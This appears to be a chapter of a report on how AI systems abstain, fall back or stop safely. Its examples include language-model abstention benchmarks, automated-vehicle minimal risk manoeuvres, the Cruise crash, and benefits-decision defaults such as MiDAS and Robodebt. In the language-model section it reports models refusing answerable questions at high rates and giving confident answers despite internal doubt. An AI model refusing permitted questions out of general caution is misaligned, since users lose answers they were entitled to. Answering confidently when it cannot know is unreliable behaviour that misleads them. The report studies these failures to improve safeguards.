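The bank in the earlier example had 100 self-employed applicants, 40 of whom the main model misjudged. Suppose the model declines to decide 50 of these applications, including 15 that it would have misjudged. It decides the other 50 and gets 25 of them wrong, so its error rate for the self-employed rises from 40% to 50%. Half of the group also has to wait for a loan officer, while most employees get an immediate decision. A provider should therefore report risk and coverage for each group at the threshold it plans to use.

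Changing the threshold may not solve the problem, because the remaining errors can be those with the highest confidence scores. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that makes accuracy more equal across groups before the model declines any cases. Declining cases then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires the provider to know each training example's group, which may be difficult when the groups depend on sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity.

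### Language models that decline

A chatbot can decline to answer by saying, for example, that it lacks the necessary information. Suppose a dog's owner asks how much to give of a drug prescribed at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The chatbot should ask for the weight instead of assuming one.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lack necessary details, some rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer. The models declined almost all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and almost none in a set of medical ones. Larger versions of the same model were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Two models that had received extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the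 versions without it. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that reasoning models can distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, although the models' answers did not reflect this. Kirichenko and colleagues increased refusals with written instructions, but doubted that this addressed the underlying weakness.

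The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models do better on some tests. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 59% overall, compared with 33% for the older GPT-4o, but a provider would want a much higher score from a safeguard.

Other results suggest that refusals may reflect a model's general caution more than the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to decline. When the right answer was among the choices, refusal rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one should have made refusal the only correct response, but it raised the refusal rate by only 5 percentage points on average and 11 at most.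 Some refusals of answerable questions may have been sensible, because a model should decline when it does not know the answer. But a provider who switched between these models could see a large change in the number of referred cases, even with the same questions.

The alternative is to leave the decision to a separate component that estimates confidence after the model has answered. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with three methods that train a model to decline by itself. They trained each model only to answer accurately, then added a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal signals to predict whether an answer is right. At the same coverage, the probe's average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the best training method, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of the other two. However, the probe did better than the best method in only 17 of 27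 comparisons.

These experiments used factual questions, so they do not show how well a probe would work for CVs or loan applications. A practical advantage of the separate component is that a provider can change its threshold at any time, for instance when the fallback becomes more expensive, whereas the coverage of a model trained to decline is largely fixed.

The provider must refit the probe whenever it retrains the model. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but that a refitted probe still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before.

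## Stopping safely when the system controls something physical

The provider of a system that controls something physical has to work out in advance which state is safe and how the machine will reach it. If a car's model produces no output at 50 km/h, the car keeps moving and can't wait for a person to decide, as a loan application can when a credit model produces no output.

### Comparing the hazards

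For each fault, engineers first list the hazards of continuing normally, continuing in a degraded mode (such as at lower speed or with fewer functions), and stopping. They then compare the three options in every operating condition the machine may meet, because the least dangerous option in one condition may be the most dangerous in another.

For an industrial robot, stopping is nearly always the safest option. A stationary arm causes little harm beyond lost production, provided that its brakes hold when the power fails and the gripper does not drop its load.

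A ventilator cannot safely stop, because a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes. If a learned component adjusts the pressure and its outputs become doubtful, the machine should return to fixed settings that a doctor has approved and sound an alarm. Like a fly-by-wire aircraft, a ventilator has to be fail-operational, with a second means of control ready at all times.

Whether stopping is safe for a car depends on its situation at the time. The table gives invented figures for the number of serious crashes per 100,000 occasions when a driverless car has lost some of its sensors.

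| Situation | Carry on at normal speed | Drive on slowly to a safer place | Stop in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy tunnel, one of several cameras lost | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Quiet street, one of several cameras lost | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Busy tunnel, all forward sensors lost | 20,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

If the car loses one camera, it should drive slowly out if it is in the tunnel, but stop at once if it is on the quiet street. If it loses all its forward sensors, it should stop even in the tunnel, although stopping there is as dangerous as before. Smoke filling the tunnel would change the figures again. No single state is safe for this car in every situation, so it can choose well only if it can detect which of the situations in the table applies.

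### Slowing down, pulling over and standing still

Automated driving is the best-documented example of how engineers and regulators handle this choice, although Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to describe its fallback strategy, which can include a lower maximum speed, a minimal risk manoeuvre and intervention by a remote operator.

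A minimal risk manoeuvre brings a vehicle to a stop in a safe condition. The resulting minimal risk condition is a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". A car that slows from 100 to 60 km/h because of heavy rain is in a degraded mode. If the rain gets worse and the car pulls onto the hard shoulder, it is performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it reaches the minimal risk condition once it has stopped there.

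The United Nations' vehicle rules, which many countries apply, use similar terms. Under UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre by itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, or after a severe failure. A broader regulation on automated driving, provisionally No. 185, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object.

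The new draft uses the term "mitigated" risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, a proposal from May 2026 replaced one of the last mentions of a minimal risk manoeuvre, in an annex, with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". BSI, the British standards body, made a comparable change in *Minimal risk condition* (2020). The January version defined the term as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", while the June version defined it as a stable, stopped condition that serves to "reduce" the risk of a crash. The weaker words are more accurate, because a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway has reduced one risk but is still in more than minimal danger.

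The definitions also leave open where the vehicle should stop, which is one reason the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which contains guidance proposed for the UN draft, expects a full stop with the parking brake on. It says the vehicle could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the system can still do. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the American engineering society, adds that a vehicle that has left the conditions it was designed for must aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules on the way.

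After a failure, a vehicle needs more working equipment to reach a better stopping place. The international standard ISO 23793-1, as iTeh Standards summarises it, distinguishes stops in the traffic lane from stops on the shoulder, and calls the two simplest types a straight stop and an in-lane stop. A straight stop needs little more than brakes. An in-lane stop also needs steering and a view of the lane markings, and reaching the shoulder means checking for traffic alongside. Even a simple stop from 100 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 96 metres at a deceleration of 4 m/s², and something has to steer the car around any bend on the way. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that a vehicle with fewer working functions can aim for a less demanding one.

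The rule can be simpler where driving is slow and confined. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* sets requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. If the system recognises damage to the vehicle or misuse, it must go directly to the minimal risk condition. The car may leave that condition when a driver switches it to manual mode and drives away.

### The Cruise crash

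On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco during a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer. According to the recall document published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a human-driven car in the next lane hit the pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi steered right and braked hard, but still struck her.

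The taxi then stopped (Fortune, 2024). But its collision-detection software had classified the impact as a side impact, and the system was programmed to respond to those by pulling over out of traffic. The taxi moved off with the pedestrian beneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Pulling over after a side impact is sensible because a car stopped in traffic may be hit again. The steering, brakes and motors carried out the manoeuvre, but the system had misidentified what had happened. A spare steering motor or a second computer with the same software would therefore have changed nothing. The standard on minimal risk manoeuvres would not have helped much either, because it does not cover how to detect when one is needed.

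Moving when someone is trapped under the car is also far more dangerous than staying put when no one is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a taxi that stays in its lane after a collision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit again with serious injuries, and that pulling over cuts this to 1 in 10,000. If pulling over is certain to injure anyone trapped underneath, it is the better choice only when the chance that someone is there is below about 1 in 1,100. Even if a side impact is the most likely explanation, the car should stay where it is unless the system has positive evidence that the space under and around it is clear.

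Regulators have moved towards that default. A draft UN global technical regulation, separate from No. 185, included "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" among a vehicle's duties after a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected in its comments on the draft that such agents may be far away. The objection has some force, for example if the car has stopped on a railway crossing, but it supports letting someone authorise a move rather than letting the car move on a guess.

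The EU regulation of 2022 has a provision of this kind. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, a person on board may ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, and a remote operator may do so if it is safe. The speed limit gives little protection by itself, since a car at 6 km/h covers 6 metres in under four seconds. Protection depends on whether the operator can see something the system missed, and a remote operator who has only the car's own cameras may also be unable to see under the car.

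The crash also showed the importance of recording what happens after the first stop. According to Fortune, Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. A law firm's review, which Cruise published, found that the company played or tried to play them a video of the dragging but did not mention the dragging in words. The review did not establish any intent to deceive. The UN draft would require manufacturers to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that this requirement does not apply if the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occur on the way. An injury may have to be reported on other grounds, but a near miss of the same kind could go unreported, even though near misses would reveal the fault early.

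### When the whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo driverless taxis stopped, some at junctions where they held up other traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases a car sends a request to Waymo's staff for confirmation before proceeding. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that staff answered some of them late, and those cars stood still until the answers came.

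A single car that waits for confirmation at a dark junction is being cautious, and other drivers can go round it. The trouble came from many cars asking for confirmation at once. Suppose ten staff each need a minute to answer a request. At two requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait for a free member of staff. If 300 cars send a request at the same moment, the last one waits at its junction for half an hour and could block a fire engine.

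Average figures conceal the risk of a whole fleet stopping at once. If each of 300 cars is stopped 1% of the time, independently of the others, about three are stopped at any moment, and thirty almost never are. If a shared cause also stops the entire fleet 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, the average rises only to 3.3. A report on stops per car would show almost no change, but for those nine hours all 300 cars are standing in the road. Redundant hardware can also fail from a common cause, but here the shared cause triggers the safety response, which every car may carry out perfectly.

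Many driverless taxis can stop at once because they share a software version, a map, a mobile network, a remote-assistance centre and the same weather. Testing vehicles one at a time will not show what happens when a shared cause affects many of them. The UN draft has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2026 proposal to revise the guidance on it. Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). This monitoring should include the largest number of vehicles stopped at the same time in one area, since counting each vehicle's stops separately would not show how many stopped together.

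An operator can reduce the risk by giving cars a fallback that doesn't depend on an answer from remote staff, such as turning into a side street before the junction. The operator can also withdraw cars from an area as soon as the first few report dark traffic lights, while the staff can still keep up.

### Electricity and water

Article 15(4) will apply directly to AI safety components in water supply as well as electricity, because Annex III covers both.

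Suppose four power lines supply a region that needs 320 megawatts, and each carries 80. A learned component estimates from the weather how much each line can safely carry, and today its limit is 100 megawatts per line. When the input data is unlike its training data, a relay takes over with a conservative fixed limit of 70 megawatts per line. If this happens on one line, the grid operator moves 10 megawatts to the other three, which have spare capacity. If a record heatwave makes the data unfamiliar on all four lines, the combined limit falls to 280 megawatts, 40 less than the region needs. If the relays also disconnect any line carrying more than 70, all four lines trip and the region loses all power.

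The cautious limit is safe when applied to one line but causes a blackout when applied to four, so a provider that examined only a single line would have approved it. Because overhead lines take some minutes to heat up, a better fallback could keep the last trusted limit for a short time, then lower the limits one line at a time while the operator reduces demand. It could use automatic disconnection only for a measured overload.

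Germany had this problem with solar installations, without any AI involved. Grid rules had required the installations to switch off when the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, which was a sensible precaution while there were few of them. Once there were very many, a simultaneous switch-off could have removed more power than the European grid held in reserve. In 2012 the German government ordered a refit that spread the response over a range of frequencies.

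Water supply usually allows more time. If a learned component controls the chlorine dose and its outputs become doubtful, continuing risks an overdose, and stopping the dosing sends out water that is not disinfected. Stopping the pumps as well avoids both, but pressure in the pipes then falls and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks. If the plant has 6,000 cubic metres of treated water in a tank and demand is 500 an hour, it can stop treatment for up to twelve hours while the pumps keep drawing from the tank. If the tank is nearly empty, a fixed dose within tested limits is probably safer. The system therefore needs a reliable reading of the tank level, just as the Cruise taxi needed reliable information about what was under it.

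The fleet problem can also cross company boundaries. If forty water companies use the same dosing model, a faulty update could send all forty plants into fallback on the same morning, and they may all call on the same few engineers or the same supplier of bottled water. Each deployer sees only its own plant, while the provider knows how many plants run the same version, so analysing a simultaneous fallback is mainly the provider's job. The instructions for use should state what each plant must be able to do without outside help.

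## Safe defaults for hiring, credit, benefits and other decisions

Switching off a system that makes decisions about people does not settle what happens to them. If a benefits system goes down on the last day of the month, claimants whose renewals are due will still either receive their money the next morning or not. A system's default is the outcome that applies while the system cannot be trusted. For these systems, choosing a default is the closest equivalent to defining the "safe state" in Article 14(4)(e).

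### Failures that leave no trace

A model's wrong decisions usually look like its right ones, but some are easier to detect than others. A lender that approves someone who cannot repay will see the missed payments in its accounts, but if it rejects someone who would have repaid, it never learns of the mistake. A model that has become far too strict may even seem to have improved, because fewer of the people it approves miss payments. Employers know just as little about how the applicants they rejected would have performed. A benefits agency can learn of wrong decisions through appeals, but only from people who know about the decision and can manage the procedure.

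Suspending a faulty system helps only if the default that replaces it is better. Suppose a benefits model wrongly refuses 4% of the claimants who qualify. If the agency switches the model off and pays nobody until it is repaired, every qualifying claimant goes without money.

### Six possible defaults

The table lists the main options. An agency or company can combine them, for instance by paying claimants provisionally while they wait for a caseworker.

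| Default | Who bears the harm if it is wrong | Whether it can be reversed | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present position | The payer, if a recipient no longer qualifies; new applicants, who have nothing to keep | Mostly, with later payments or repayments | Overpayments grow steadily, and new applicants run out of savings |
| Grant provisionally | The payer or lender, and later the recipient who has to repay | Poorly, once the money is spent | The possible debt grows every month |
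| Refuse provisionally | The applicant | Arrears can be paid, but an eviction is hard to undo | Harm can jump suddenly, as when rent falls due |
| Use simpler rules | People whose circumstances the rules do not fit | Yes, if the inputs still exist | The same kinds of people lose out each time |
| Queue for a person | Everyone in the queue | Lost time cannot be returned | The wait lengthens if cases arrive faster than staff decide them |
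| Reopen past decisions | People who relied on an approval that the agency now withdraws | Money can be returned, but a filled job cannot | Evidence disappears while the original harm continues |

The effect of a default that keeps a person's current position depends on the type of case. Payments continue if the person is renewing a benefit, but a first-time claimant gets nothing. A provider therefore needs a default for each type of case, even if one system handles them all.

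A default that queues cases for human review also needs to specify what applies during the wait. In hiring, the safest default for a CV ranker is to hold back offers as well as rankings. Until the employer makes an offer, it can extend the deadline by a week and have recruiters read the applications, which does little harm. Once someone else has the job, a wrongly rejected applicant can expect at most compensation or an interview for the next vacancy.

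### A loss table for two decisions

Suppose a benefits agency's system fails with 100 renewals waiting, and correct decisions will take a month. Each renewal is worth €800 a month, and 90 of the claimants still qualify. If the agency wrongly keeps paying someone, it later recovers half of the money and loses €400. If it wrongly withholds a payment, it pays the full amount a month late, but it values the claimant's loss from the delay at €1,500, for late fees, expensive borrowing and the risk of losing a home.

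A bank has 100 loan applications waiting, and 80 of the applicants would repay. A loan to someone who cannot repay costs the bank €5,000 and does €3,000 of harm to the borrower. Making a good applicant wait a month causes a loss of €200.

Each organisation could also apply a few fixed rules. The agency's rules wrongly stop 9 of the 90 valid renewals and continue 3 of the 10 invalid ones. The bank's rules approve 50 of the 80 good applicants and 1 of the 20 bad ones. All these figures are invented.

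| Default for one month | Loss on 100 benefit renewals | Loss on 100 loan applications |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or approve everyone | €4,000 | €160,000 |
| Withhold or refuse for now | €135,000 | €16,000 |
| Apply simple rules | €14,700 | €14,000 |

The agency should keep paying, and the bank should either refuse loans for now or use its simple rules. The bank's two options are close. If the rules let through two bad loans instead of one, the loss from using them rises to €22,000 and refusing becomes the better default, so the bank would have to test the rules before relying on them.

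For a choice between granting and refusing everyone, let s be the share of people who qualify, W the loss from wrongly refusing one of them and O the loss from wrongly granting. Granting is better when

sW > (1 − s)O, or s > O / (O + W)

For the renewals, the threshold is 400/1,900, or 21%, so the agency should keep paying if more than 21% of claimants still qualify. For the loans, it is 8,000/8,200, or about 98%, so the bank should approve everyone only if more than about 98% of applicants would repay.

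The €1,500 loss to each claimant is the most debatable figure, but withholding becomes the better choice only if that loss falls below about €44. If the agency left the loss out altogether, however, withholding would appear to cost nothing, since the agency pays the arrears later anyway.

New claims are harder because the agency has no earlier check to rely on and may be dealing with invented identities. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency has used both defaults. During the pandemic it paid quickly and overpaid an estimated $3.9 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Audit* (2021). The agency defended itself in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), saying that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to rush money to people in need.

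The agency also withheld money on a large scale. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, quotes a state audit of about 800,000 fraud investigations that were still open in December 2022. The agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Many of these claims may have been fraudulent, but any honest claimants were still waiting for their money. The $3.9 billion has to be weighed against the hardship that slower payment would have caused, so it does not by itself prove that paying quickly was a mistake.

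### Where refusal is the safe default

In computer security, "fail-safe defaults" has meant since the 1970s that a system denies access to a file unless a rule expressly permits it. One reason is that the designers of a large system will give some files too little thought, and those files are safer closed.

The principle also makes mistakes easier to detect. An error in a list of permitted users will probably stop a legitimate user from opening a file, and that user will complain, whereas an error in a list of forbidden users may let in an intruder, who will not report it.

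The electronic passport gates at British airports illustrate the principle. They compare a traveller's face with the photo stored in the passport and check the traveller's details against government records. On the evening of 7 May 2024, a network fault put the gates out of action across the country until shortly after midnight. Border Force officers checked passengers by hand, and some people queued for hours. The delay was unpleasant, but passengers knew about it at once and could turn to an officer. Opening the gates would have admitted people whom nobody had checked, which is much harder to correct afterwards.

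Face matching of this kind uses machine learning, but the failure that evening was in the network, so a second face-matching model would not have opened any gates. The manual desks are a good backup only if officers can do their checks without that network.

Both arguments for refusal fail for benefits. A claimant left without money may lose a home, which is far worse than the afternoon a user may lose when they cannot open a file. People also cannot complain about a refusal they have not heard of. American law reflects the difference in harm. As the federal appeals court explains in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970 that the state must hold a hearing before it ends welfare payments, so payments continue until then.

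### A fallback with a different standard

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent the regulator, Ofqual, a grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual then used a statistical formula to bring the grades into line with earlier years. For most A-level classes, it calculated how many pupils should get each grade, largely from the school's past results, and assigned the grades in order of rank. An outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore miss the top grade, whatever grade the teachers had submitted.

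About 39% of the A-level grades published on 13 August were lower than the teachers' grades. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual gave pupils their teachers' grades instead, except where the formula had produced a higher one.

The replacement was quick because Ofqual already held the teachers' grades. No pupil received a lower grade than the one already published. But the teachers had graded more generously than examiners usually do. About 25% of A-level grades were A or A* in 2019, compared with about 28% under the formula and about 38% after the change. Many more applicants now met their university offers, and some universities asked students to wait a year. Applicants from other years had to compete against the higher grades, although the formula had never assessed them.

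Ofqual's staff designed each step of its formula, so it was not machine learning in the usual sense. But a provider who falls back from a learned model to human judgement would face the same problem if the two apply different standards. If a credit model approves 60% of applicants and loan officers approve 75%, an outage changes the bank's lending policy. The provider can detect the difference in advance by comparing the model's and the loan officers' decisions on the same past cases.

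### Decisions that nobody stopped

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to find fraud. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), MiDAS looked for discrepancies between employers' wage records and people's claims, and followed fixed "logic trees" from there:

1. It sent the claimant a questionnaire.
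2. If no answer arrived within 10 days, or 14 for people who used paper, it recorded deliberate fraud.
3. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain answers, even if she also wrote that she had not meant to mislead anyone.
4. It demanded the money back, with a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it arranged for the state to take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

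MiDAS therefore defaulted to a finding of fraud when information was missing. Many of the people it accused had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked the online accounts where the agency posted its questionnaire. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, last received benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire in May 2014 and a year later charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, which is hardly evidence of fraud.

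The system flagged 53,633 cases, and a state review of some of them found 93% of the fraud findings wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The error rate was lower but still high in a later batch, in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5% for the 14,454 cases reviewed by then. One likely reason staff did not prevent more of these errors is that the agency had them decide with the same logic trees as the system, so they provided little independent check on it.

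In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a 13-week quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her wages average about $460 a week, so she appears to have worked during every week of her claim.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar method. It averaged income reported to the tax office and compared the result with what people on benefits had declared. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023).

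Michigan ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, nearly two years after they began, and Robodebt's averaging ended after a court case. Neither system was hard to switch off, but nothing obliged officials to act sooner. In its response to the royal commission on Robodebt, the Australian Government accepts that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

A third case suggests that even a deliberate stop can be incomplete. In 2022 Australia changed its law to require officials to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling benefits for repeated missed obligations, but the computer system kept cancelling them automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their payments this way before the department paused such cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 automatic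 cancellations followed under a different section of the law, and the department did not pause those until September.

MiDAS and Robodebt applied rules written by people and used no machine learning. The AI Act's recitals exclude such software from its definition of AI, so the Act would probably not cover them. They are still useful evidence, because a learned system can make decisions on the same scale and its faults are harder to find. Once Michigan knew that averaging was wrong, it could look for the cases that had used it, but a learned model that flags irregular earnings may contain no single rule that identifies the people it has harmed.

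### Designing decisions that can be undone

Money is easier to return than a home or a credit rating. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that people wrongly accused by the agency's MiDAS system lost homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years. A system can prevent much of this lasting damage by delaying steps that are hard to reverse until the person has had a chance to object.

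An objection also has to stop the process. Grant Bauserman filed a timely protest after Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from him (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while the dispute was still open, then declared its own findings void that September. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's benefits agency suspend recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows it to continue. Software can do this with a simple rule that blocks collection while an objection is open.

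Staff need the information that the system had at the time to decide a case again. Michigan's agency often lacked it, because its records showed quarterly wages and employers were often reluctant to supply weekly figures, so it reversed those findings without establishing what the person had earned. A provider should store each decision's inputs, output and model version so that it can later run a corrected model on the old inputs and find the cases in which the answer changes. EU data-protection law does not allow a company to keep personal data indefinitely, so the company has to justify the storage period, for example by the time people have to challenge a decision.

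Reopening decisions in bulk is faster than reopening them individually, but less precise. Australia reduced every debt based on income averaging to zero in 2020, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. Michigan reviewed its roughly 50,000 cases individually and expected to finish in July 2017, almost two years after it switched off the automatic findings. It upheld 7,582 of the first 14,454 cases that staff had partly handled, so cancelling everything would have forgiven much of what it still considered fraud. A provider could combine the two approaches by reversing everyone's penalties at once and then checking the underlying amounts.

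### Notice, triggers and time limits

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III helps to make decisions about them. It does not specifically require them to say when a fallback made the decision. That is worth adding because a person refused by a cruder rule has a particular reason to ask for a review. The notice should reach people who have no reason to log in to an online account. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case, missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used. Deployers should also tell people who receive a provisional payment that they may have to repay it.

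The trigger for suspending a system should be a number fixed in advance. Otherwise, an official who wants to stop the system has to persuade colleagues who depend on it. Suppose an agency draws 20 refusals at random each month, decides them afresh, and suspends automatic refusals if more than five were wrong. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a sample will trigger a suspension by chance about once in 3,000 months. If 47.5% are wrong, as in Michigan's partly staffed cases, the first sample has about a 97% chance of triggering one.

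The sample has to include people who did not complain, because many of them may not know that they could. The staff who decide the cases again also need to work from the law and the evidence instead of the system's rules. The suspension must cover every route to the same result, or cancellations will continue as they did for the 45 Australians.

A fallback also needs an end date, because its losses accumulate. In the renewals example, paying everyone costs €4,000 a month. If a caseworker can check a claim for €60, checking all 100 costs €6,000, as much as the agency loses in six weeks of paying without checks. Waiting longer than that makes sense only if no caseworkers are available. The losses may also grow faster once people learn that nobody is checking, because more of them may keep claiming after they find work.

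The faulty system must not switch back on automatically at the end date. The Ombudsman recommended that Australia's automatic cancellations stay suspended until the department was satisfied that it had corrected the errors and that future cancellations would be lawful. The provider's plan has to state what happens to the people concerned if the system is still not ready when the period ends. For benefits, provisional payments could become final after, say, three months, except in cases of fraud, so that the agency bears the cost of a long outage instead of claimants who have already spent the money.

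## People as the backup

When an AI system stops or declines a case, the usual fallback is a person. Staff can take over all the work during an outage if there are enough of them and they can still do the job without the model. They can also review individual outputs while the system runs, provided they are willing to reject the wrong ones. In both roles they need the facts of the case, time to consider them and the authority to decide.

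### Staff for an outage

Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims a day and refers 2% of them, or 200, to caseworkers who can handle 250 a day. If the system fails for three days, 30,000 claims arrive and the caseworkers decide 750, which leaves 29,250 undecided. Once the system is running again, the caseworkers receive 200 referrals a day and have time for only 50 claims from the backlog, so they would need 585 days to clear it.

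With twice as many caseworkers, the agency could clear the backlog in 95 days, but 28,500 claims would still be undecided when the outage ended. To clear everything within 30 days, it would need enough staff for about 1,090 claims a day, more than four times the original number. Few agencies would pay for that, since they usually buy the system partly to save staff time.

After a server crash, the repaired system can clear most of the backlog if the agency trusts it. It would refer 2% of the 29,250 claims, or 585, to caseworkers, who could decide them in 12 days. If the agency switched the model off because its decisions were wrong, the outage lasts until someone corrects the model, and the backlog grows by 9,750 claims a day.

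The caseworkers in this example can therefore replace the system for only 2.5% of claims. A realistic plan reserves them for the most urgent cases, such as claimants about to lose their homes, and sets a safe default for everyone else while they wait. The agency also needs a way to find the urgent cases without the failed system.

### Skill after routine use of AI

Staff who rarely work without a model may become worse at working without one. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

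Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the tool was active on some days and off on others, so the doctors still performed some examinations unaided. In the three months before its introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

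The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were rushing.

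In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors might have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues replied in the same issue that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

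A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used an AI tool for colonoscopy and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the tool. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final figure was not clearly different from the first.

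The trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the tool by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the tool is removed, but a three-day outage would end before the staff had recovered.

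A Japanese hospital is a better comparison to the Polish centres in this respect. It installed an AI tool in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also alternated between aided and unaided work. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that their unaided detection did not decline over three years. However, the doctors may have improved with experience in that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

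The evidence for skill loss is therefore mixed, and it comes from doctors who still worked unaided much of the time. A caseworker who sees only the 2% of claims that a model refers gets no practice with ordinary ones. The colonoscopy studies do not measure how that lack of practice affects skill, but the risk is reason enough for a provider to test whether staff can still do the work without the model.

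### Accepting the model's mistakes

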